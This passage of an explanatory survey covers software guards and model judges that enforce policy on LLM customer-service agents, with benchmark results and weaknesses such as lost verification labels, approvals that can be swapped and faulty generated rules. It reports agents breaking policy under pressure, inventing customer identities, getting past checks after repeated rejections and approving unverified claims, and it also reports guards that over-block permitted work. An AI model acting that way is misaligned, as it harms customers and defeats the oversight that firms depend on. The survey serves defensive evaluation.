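| Model and tasks | Conformance without guard | Conformance with guard | Success without guard | Success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
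| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The guard didn't reduce success in any of these comparisons, which is encouraging because blocking calls could easily have left many tasks unfinished. But the gains don't necessarily mean that agents completed more tasks. Without the guard, a run that reaches the right result by breaking a rule counts as a failure. If the guard makes the agent reach the same result without breaking the rule, the run counts as a success. The gains are all small enough for this to explain them.

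The airline scores may also understate what a guarded agent can do, because matching one of the answer keys that Cuadron and colleagues audited required breaking the mandatory step order.

The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without the guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy 23.5% of the time and GPT-5 70.6%. Claude carried out the full harmful request 29.4% of the time and GPT-5 3.9%. With the guard, both models followed the policy every time and did no harm.

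Only seven of the 17 tasks depend on who the customer is or who owns the order. The other ten involve conditions such as an order's status or the payment method for a refund. In one of them, the customer demands a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card. Claude tried to process the refund although its instructions prohibited this, but with the guard it refused and passed the case to a human. The 23.5% therefore measures obedience to the whole policy under pressure, not how often Claude took steps in the wrong order.

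With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task by 44%, from 333 seconds without a guard to 480. Part of the increase probably comes from the extra attempts and longer conversations that follow a rejection, so the slowdown should be smaller for a model that proposes fewer forbidden calls.

### What 100% conformance means

The theorem predicts perfect scores, so these results mainly confirm that the software works as designed. They show conformance to the written rules, which can be wrong or incomplete.

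Kamath and colleagues provide an apparently unintended example. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into formal rules, then ran Qwen3-8B with those rules. Qwen3-8B scored 100% for conformance and 42.1% for success, the same as with rules written by people. They also print both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile. The human version requires the profile to belong to the user the agent identified, while the printed machine version requires only that the agent identified some user. Under that rule alone, an agent could identify Sophia Hernandez, open Aarav Anderson's profile, and still conform.

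The consent rule has a different weakness, because it relies on the model to record consent correctly. The shop's policy requires an explicit yes before the agent cancels or changes an order, but the solver can't evaluate the customer's messages. The researchers therefore added a tool, "action_confirmed", which the model calls to record that the customer has agreed. The guard blocks a cancellation without this record, but it can't check whether the customer agreed, so a model that mistook "Process my payment" for a confirmation could record one and proceed.

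A bank could close this gap in written chats by showing the customer a button and having its own software record the click. On the phone, some program would still have to interpret what the customer said.

### Fixed rules and a model as judge

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simpler language than Agent-C's, in which every rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the sender's family, and the response is to ask the user before sending the money. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider.

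How a guard responds to an out-of-order action matters as much as detecting it. Asking the user to confirm makes sense when an assistant might send her money to the wrong person, but not when a caller hasn't proved her identity, because she may be an impostor.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules mostly on single dangerous actions, such as a household robot pouring water on a laptop. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules took about one to three milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead of a person, one was so strict that it banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

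The guard can also be another language model. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to read a written policy and a conversation and decide whether the agent broke any rule. It can also explain its decision. Some of the researchers work at the bank Capital One. A bank could give such a guard its policy in plain English, and the guard could check wording that a formula can't, such as whether a notice included the address.

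However, the judge makes mistakes. On 543 test conversations, the largest DynaGuard model had an F1 score of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini. F1 combines the share of flagged conversations that contained a violation with the share of violations that the judge flagged. A score of 73% means the judge misses many violations, raises many false alarms, or both.

Kamath and colleagues compared all three guards. The conformance and success figures below are for Qwen3-32B on ordinary retail tasks. The times are averages over the retail and airline tasks.

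| Guard | Conformance | Success | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

DynaGuard doubled conformance but cut success by more than half. In the conversation about the kettles, it rejected many calls and still let the agent read the order before identifying the customer. On the retail tasks with forbidden requests, conformance was 66.7% with DynaGuard and 70.6% with no guard, a difference of about two runs in 51. If a bank had used DynaGuard to enforce an identity check, it would have frustrated honest customers and still failed to stop dishonest ones.

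AgentSpec did better, though its agents sometimes read other customers' orders or cancelled flights against the policy. Kamath and colleagues blame AgentSpec's rule language, which has no built-in way to refer to the shop's records. But AgentSpec's checks are ordinary Python functions, so a developer could probably write one that looked up an order's owner. The comparison may partly reflect how the makers of a competing system wrote the AgentSpec rules. With this model, AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C on the airline tasks, 38.7% against 35.8%.

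Better judges may well exist by now. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces a family of models trained to identify every rule that an agent's behavior violates, which would at least give the agent a full list of what to fix. But ordinary code can check the order of logged calls exactly, so a firm has little reason to accept a judge's errors on such a rule. A judge is more useful for rules that code can't evaluate.

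### The cost of checking in longer conversations

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about guards. They ran 2,970 τ-bench conversations with two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the most heavily checked design, the same model also planned each step and judged its own proposed action against the policy. After a rejection, it received the reason and could try again.

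The table shows the share of airline tasks completed within a given number of turns, whether or not the agent followed the policy.

| Model and design | 5 turns | 10 turns | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no checking | 16.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, policy checking | 9.3% | 20.7% | 23.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, no checking | 2.7% | 14.7% | 28.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, policy checking | 3.3% | 14.0% | 25.3% |

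Checking delayed GPT-OSS-20B's successes, but the model eventually succeeded as often as it did without checking. For GLM-4-9B, the gap between runs with and without checking grew from less than one point at 10 turns to about three by the end, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer conversations therefore didn't make checking clearly more harmful. Checking did increase token use, which was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high with planning and checking together.

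Giving the agent more turns didn't help much either. In a separate trial on the retail tasks, Sah and colleagues raised the limit from 15 turns to 30, and GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 3.2% to 5.2%. Raising the limit to as many as 80 turns brought no further gain.

Agents almost never completed a task without a violation. With policy checking, GLM-4-9B did so in 4.7% of airline runs and GPT-OSS-20B in none. Sah and colleagues conclude that the checker is good at spotting violations but that the agent can't find a permitted alternative afterwards. Their figures only partly support this. Across both checked designs, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the checker rejected something but no tool returned an error, so a rejection alone made little difference to models that already failed most of the time. When a run contained both a rejection and a tool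 error, success fell to 7.7%.

The checker also had no rule that the details used in a search must come from the customer. In one conversation without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share her details and asked for another way to verify. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, the tool accepted this, and the run counted as a completed task. The checker would probably have allowed this, because its instructions required it to approve every search for a user, which an agent needs to identify anyone.

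The audit found invented or ungrounded details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. That figure includes any identifier that didn't come from the shop's records, which might count some that customers typed themselves, so the true share of inventions could be lower. Sah and colleagues propose that software trace every identifier to an earlier tool result. For an identity check, the source should be the customer's own messages. Agent-C's order rule would accept an invented name that happened to match the order's owner, unless the firm added a rule about where the name came from.

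This system was not a strict guard. After three rejections in a row, the software was designed to carry out the model's last proposal anyway so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, but a bank can't call an identity check enforced if an agent can get past it after three rejections. The study is good evidence against having a small model check its own work, but it is much weaker evidence about a guard like Agent-C, where code makes the decision and a rejected call never runs.

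### Why a guard can't make a step happen

Even a perfect guard can enforce only some kinds of rules. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identified exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize the result, each of these policies is a safety property, meaning it requires that nothing bad happens at any point in a run.

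"No reading of the order before identification" is a safety property. If a trace obeys it, so does every trace you get by stopping early. The first violation is therefore always a specific step, the premature attempt to read the order, and the guard can refuse that attempt.

The guard can stop the agent from doing B before A, but blocking actions can't make the agent do A. For example, "After the customer reports an error, give her the notice" is a response rule, which the agent can satisfy at any point before the call ends. If the agent talks about something else until she hangs up, it breaks the rule without proposing a forbidden action for the guard to block.

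The theory also depends on what the guard can control. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides covering Schneider's theorem, lists the conditions: the monitor gets control at every relevant event, can block the event, and is protected from tampering. A guard on an agent's tools can meet these conditions for tool calls. It can't stop a customer from hanging up or the tenth business day from arriving, so it can't enforce a deadline by itself.

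A firm can partly fill the gap by making the missing step a condition for something the agent has to do later. "Give the notice" then becomes "don't close the case until the agent has given the notice", which is an ordinary precedence rule. The bank would also have to deliver the notice through a tool, such as one that plays a recording, so that the guard can detect it.

Agent-C has a general version of this check. When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, the solver checks whether the trace may end there. If a required later call is missing, the run ends with an error marker. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with the rules, but this guarantee doesn't cover runs that end with the marker. The missing step remains undone in those runs, but the firm can use the markers to find the cases that need attention.

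A bank can avoid delaying the investigation by blocking the closing of the case rather than the filing of the dispute. Regulation E requires the bank to begin investigating promptly, and an agent that couldn't work out why its filing kept failing might hold that up. Blocking the filing might still appeal to a bank, because the customer wants the dispute filed and the agent will try hard to file it. Even with the closing blocked, the customer may hang up without hearing the notice, so the bank also needs a timer that passes open cases to staff.

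Some software can add actions as well as block them. An AgentSpec rule, for instance, can run a predefined action in response to an event, so the bank could have the recording play as soon as the agent logs an error report. The model would no longer have to give the notice, but it would still have to recognize the report and log it.

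## What enforcement in software still leaves to the model

A software guard can block every tool call that its rules forbid and still not prevent every policy violation. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for the parts of τ²-bench's policies that software can check on tool calls, then tested five Qwen models with and without a guard. The models made at least 33 forbidden changes to records without the guard and none with it. A language model also judged the runs against the full written policies and found a violation in 9.7% of runs without the guard and 5.6% with it.

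The judge was one of the five models under test, so 5.6% is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that perfect enforcement of the coded rules removed less than half of the violations. The CXBENCH results are consistent with this, since most of the false passes failed only on requirements that needed a judge.

### Steps that happen in speech

Software can block a dispute from being filed until the trace records a notice, but that record doesn't show that the notice was accurate or that the customer understood it. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents in a system where code enforced one step and the prompt covered most of the others. Simulated customers phoned a utility company with two to four requests each, such as questioning a bill or setting up a payment plan. Fourteen agents each attempted the same 100 calls three times.

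Code enforced the identity check. The caller had to give an account number, a full name and a second detail, such as a postal code, and no account tool worked until the details matched. Later tools used the verified account, even if the model supplied a different account number. The prompt told the agent to quote a payment plan before creating it, confirm the email address before turning on paperless billing, and report a declined payment accurately, but the software did not enforce these instructions.

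A language model graded each call on three checks. Agents passed the first, which prohibited disclosing anything or using account tools before verification, in 99.0% of graded calls. They passed the second, which required the right account changes in the right order, in 54.8%. The third covered everything else, including quotes, consent and spoken figures. Meyer and colleagues give no separate rate for it, but their totals imply that about 55% of graded calls passed the first two checks and only about 30% passed all three, so roughly a quarter failed only the third. The totals don't show how many of those failures involved missing consent rather than other errors, such as a wrong balance.

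The gap between 99.0% and 54.8% overstates the benefit of enforcement, because an agent that does nothing passes the first check and usually fails the second. The enforced check was also fairly lenient. It accepted similar-sounding names, and 1,027 callers passed verification only for that reason.

The same company's earlier test, *VAmoS Bench*, relied on the prompt to enforce both verification and step order. The agent had to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, agents passed one of 33 calls. They passed 13 of 33 calls in which an unverified caller tried to find out which detail was wrong. In the newer test, the verification tool returns only whether the details match, so the agent does not know which detail is wrong, although it could still guess. The two tests differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison of scores.

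Firms can't rely on customers to notice these failures. In the utility test, the simulated caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, and 1,122 of them (54.2%) had failed at least one check. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether a tool recorded it. A firm could avoid this by having the program announce the result directly from the tool's response.

Software could also enforce more of the order than it did here. The agent had separate tools for quoting a payment plan and creating it, so a guard could require a quote and then a reply before the agent creates the plan. But the reply might not come from the caller, because agents sometimes treated a television in the background as the customer. They completed 8.6% of calls with a television on, compared with 38.7% without background noise.

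When the same notice suits every customer, the best remedy is to have the program play fixed wording. When the wording has to vary, a second model can review the conversation before each change to the records. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that turns an airline's policy into 86 questions for such a reviewer, including whether the agent listed the details of a cancellation and the customer said yes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) separates requirements that a lookup can check from those that depend on the conversation, which helps a firm decide where it needs a reviewer.

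However, review takes time. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that their own version of PolicyGuard made simulated conversations take 74% longer. The reviewer can also misread the conversation, and even a correct review shows only what the two parties said. To test whether the customer understood the debit notice, the agent would have to ask her a question, such as where she will send the letter, and a model would have to judge her answer.

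### Claims that a step is complete

A guard enforces very little if it relies on the model's report that a step is complete. The risk grows when several models share the work, because the one that approves an action may see only a summary. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested the effect of summaries that keep the claim that someone authorized an action but drop the warning that nobody verified the claim.

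The test used 40 actions that would be legitimate only with authorization, such as issuing a $480 refund. The approving model received each action with a note claiming authorization. The note was labeled "unverified", had no label, or described the claim as verified. The table shows approval rates for five of the 11 models.

| Model | Labelled unverified | No label | Labelled verified |
|---|---|---|---|
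| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Once the warning label was gone, the models treated the claim almost exactly as if someone had verified it. Mistral ignored the label altogether, and several other small models approved most of the actions even when the label was there.

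Ordinary processing can lose the warning. When five models shortened notes for storage, they lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases. Hu then built a chain in which one model summarized the note, a second shortened it, and a third decided. Approval of the risky actions rose from at most 5% with the label intact to between 57% and 81%.

A better summarizer helped only a little. It kept the wording of the warning 98% of the time, but the final models still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. In the examples Hu gives, the summary presents the authorization as fact and puts the caveat at the end. Telling the approving model to reject unverified claims worked for two Qwen models, made a smaller one worse, and led Llama to reject many legitimate requests.

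Nine of the 11 models were open-weight with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may interpret such notes more accurately. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the two hosted models, showed the largest change, so a firm shouldn't assume that the problem affects only small models.

Hu recommends storing the verification status as data attached to the claim, separate from the text that models rewrite, but did not build such a system. Sankar and colleagues built a guard that takes a similar approach. It reads the firm's records and its own log of earlier events, and ignores any statement in the conversation that the customer has already approved. For the disputed debit, the bank could have an "identity verified" field that only the identity tool can set and that includes the customer's number and the time of the check. Agent-C's consent rule lacks this protection because the model itself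 records that the customer agreed.

### An approval for one action only

A genuine approval can still authorize the wrong action. Suppose the customer agrees to a $100 dispute, and the agent then changes the date or the amount. If the software stored only "customer confirmed", it will submit a dispute she never agreed to.

European payment rules already address this for online payments. The code that authorizes a payment must be linked to the amount and payee shown to the payer, and changing either invalidates the code. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose a similar standard for agents. An approval must cover exactly the action that runs, and an agent under someone else's control must be unable to produce that approval.

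Common development tools often let an action change between approval and execution. Of the eight approval mechanisms Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for this, three prevented it, one partly prevented it, and four did not. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products, including ChatGPT Actions, tie an approval to the tool rather than to the literal command. In a bank, that would be like approving "submit a dispute" without specifying which dispute.

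The simplest fix is to save the whole action when asking for approval and then run the saved copy. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the tool's name and inputs, pauses, and resumes from that record after approval. Sankar and colleagues also make each confirmation valid only once and tie it to the state of the records when the customer gave it. CXBENCH's controlled submission provides part of this protection by comparing the dispute with the fields the customer confirmed.

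*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) adds the policy version and the path the run took to the checks. The software runs all of these checks immediately before an irreversible action, and only the component that runs them holds the password or key needed to act, so an agent can't avoid them by calling the outside system directly. The evidence for this design is still thin, consisting of 999 artificial workflow plans and a replay of about 271,000 past cases, with no trial in a working business.

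The approver also needs to see the real action. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a description that software had generated from the actual request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. The study didn't test people, so the figures don't show how well a customer or supervisor would do. But the principle is easy to apply to the debit call, where the program could read the stored draft to the customer instead of letting the model paraphrase it.

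Some violations don't appear in any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes requests in which the tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, but the action completes a sequence that the policy forbids. A bank might allow an agent to change a customer's phone number and to send a security code, but not to send the code to a number it changed a minute earlier. A supervisor who approves each request separately could miss this. The paper recommends showing the approver the combined effect of all the actions in the run, based on a record that doesn't rely on what the agent says it did. If the bank can define the forbidden sequence in advance, an ordinary guard can block it.

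### Mistakes in the rules

A guard also enforces any mistakes in its rules. Yu, Kim and Choi measured how often a language model makes such mistakes when it writes the rules. They had a 26-billion-parameter model translate τ²-bench's airline and shop policies into candidate rules. Simple automated checks found structural faults in 37% of the 79 airline rules and 13% of the 53 shop rules.

The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could get past the first step. Another rule needlessly required the customer's confirmation before the agent used any of eight tools that only read information. A much larger model made fewer mistakes of this kind, but six of its 91 candidate rules still depended on an input that the tool didn't have.

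After these checks, the remaining rules reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the share that broke the shop's from 30.8% to 6.9%. A firm can therefore save work by letting a model draft the rules, as long as the firm checks the draft before using it.

People soon complain when a rule blocks too much, but they may not notice when it allows too much. As *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, enforcement can't restore a condition the formal policy omits. For instance, if the coded version of the health privacy rule checks only the requester's identity, the guard will let a customer's brother read her test results once he has proved his.

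Translating the coded rules back into English and comparing them with the original can reveal such omissions. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this method found 26 of 31 errors, or 24 when a different model made the comparison. The errors it missed were the most worrying kind, where the rule stayed close to the original wording but lost a condition or named the wrong object. The paper also describes a limitation of the enforcement software, which treats duties expressed with "must" only as permissions, so "the agent must give the notice" would become "the agent may give the notice."

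*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that rules generated by language models were close to those written by people, but warns that ambiguous text can produce wrong or incomplete rules. Timing is a particular weakness, and the paper warns that a compact rule language may not capture time constraints.

People find these rules hard too. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), participants explained formulas in temporal logic, the notation used earlier for precedence rules, in plain English. Between 15% and 24% of their answers were wrong, depending on the round. A common mistake was to miss that the "until" formula ¬B U A requires A to happen eventually. Half the participants in one round and nine of 11 in another made this mistake. A developer who made it might leave out the second half of the precedence formula. Every call that never reached A would then count as a violation, even if the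 customer only wanted to know the opening hours.

No single check catches all of these errors, so a firm needs several. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends checking that each relevant written requirement has at least one matching rule. Yu, Kim and Choi also replay old conversations to see what the rules would have blocked. One rule from an earlier trial would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed their tasks, a clear sign of a problem.

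A person still needs to interpret replay results. Many runs that appear successful contain violations, as in CXBENCH, so a good rule could block many of their calls. Replay is also poor at finding a missing condition unless the old conversations include cases where it mattered. The firm should therefore add test cases for each exception and have someone who knows the law decide the right answer.

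Even carefully reviewed rules can differ from the written policy. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their rules and then corrected them by hand. Two of the final 45 rules were stricter than the policy, and the guard blocked 164 calls solely because of them.

### Missing and unneeded approvals

Many procedures require a person to approve certain cases. If the model decides which cases those are, it can skip the approval even when the rest of the process is strictly controlled. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) studied this with 166 synthetic profiles of new employees at a contact center. The company's policy required human approval for 43 of them because they combined high data access with a management role or contractor status.

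Two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, assigned each profile to one of three levels: standard handling, enhanced handling or human approval. The researchers then added software that calculated the lowest level the policy allowed and used either that minimum or the model's choice, whichever was stricter. If the model gave an invalid answer, the software applied the policy directly.

| Model and design | Required approvals requested | Unneeded approvals requested |
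|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no minimum | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, with minimum | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, no minimum | 43 of 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1, with minimum | 43 of 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 placed all 43 sensitive profiles in the enhanced category, one level too low. It rated them as higher risk but didn't request approval. Its overall accuracy was still 74%, because most profiles didn't need approval, so a firm that looked only at accuracy could have missed that the model never involved a person.

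However, the researchers didn't give the models the company's policy. The result shows that a model's own risk assessment may not match a firm's threshold, but not whether Qwen2.5 would have ignored a written rule. The perfect scores with the minimum are unsurprising because the same policy determined both the minimum and the correct answers. In one run, the minimum raised 143 of Qwen2.5's 166 choices. As Pacella and colleagues acknowledge, a simple rule could have made this decision without a model.

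That is a good reason to use a plain rule whenever reliable records determine who needs approval. The minimum is more useful when a firm wants the model to add caution in unusual cases but never remove a required review. The minimum also depends on accurate inputs. If the records list a contractor as a junior employee, the software will calculate it incorrectly.

A minimum does not prevent unneeded approvals, because it never lowers the model's choice. Llama 3.1 still sent eight profiles to a person unnecessarily, and Pacella and colleagues suggest adding upper limits in future work. A bank could set an upper limit for cases that its policy clearly exempts, though it would need to test the exemption first.

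An exemption from human review can let through many cases that a reviewer would have decided differently. Bindschaedler and colleagues took past decisions on machine translations and applied a rule that let short, apparently low-risk passages skip review. In about 63% of the extra cases that skipped review, the outcome differed from the human reviewer's original decision. In code review, reusing earlier decisions and exempting documentation changes removed 8.5% of reviews, and the outcome differed in only about 1% of the skipped cases. A bank can run the same comparison on its past approvals before it lets the software skip new ones.
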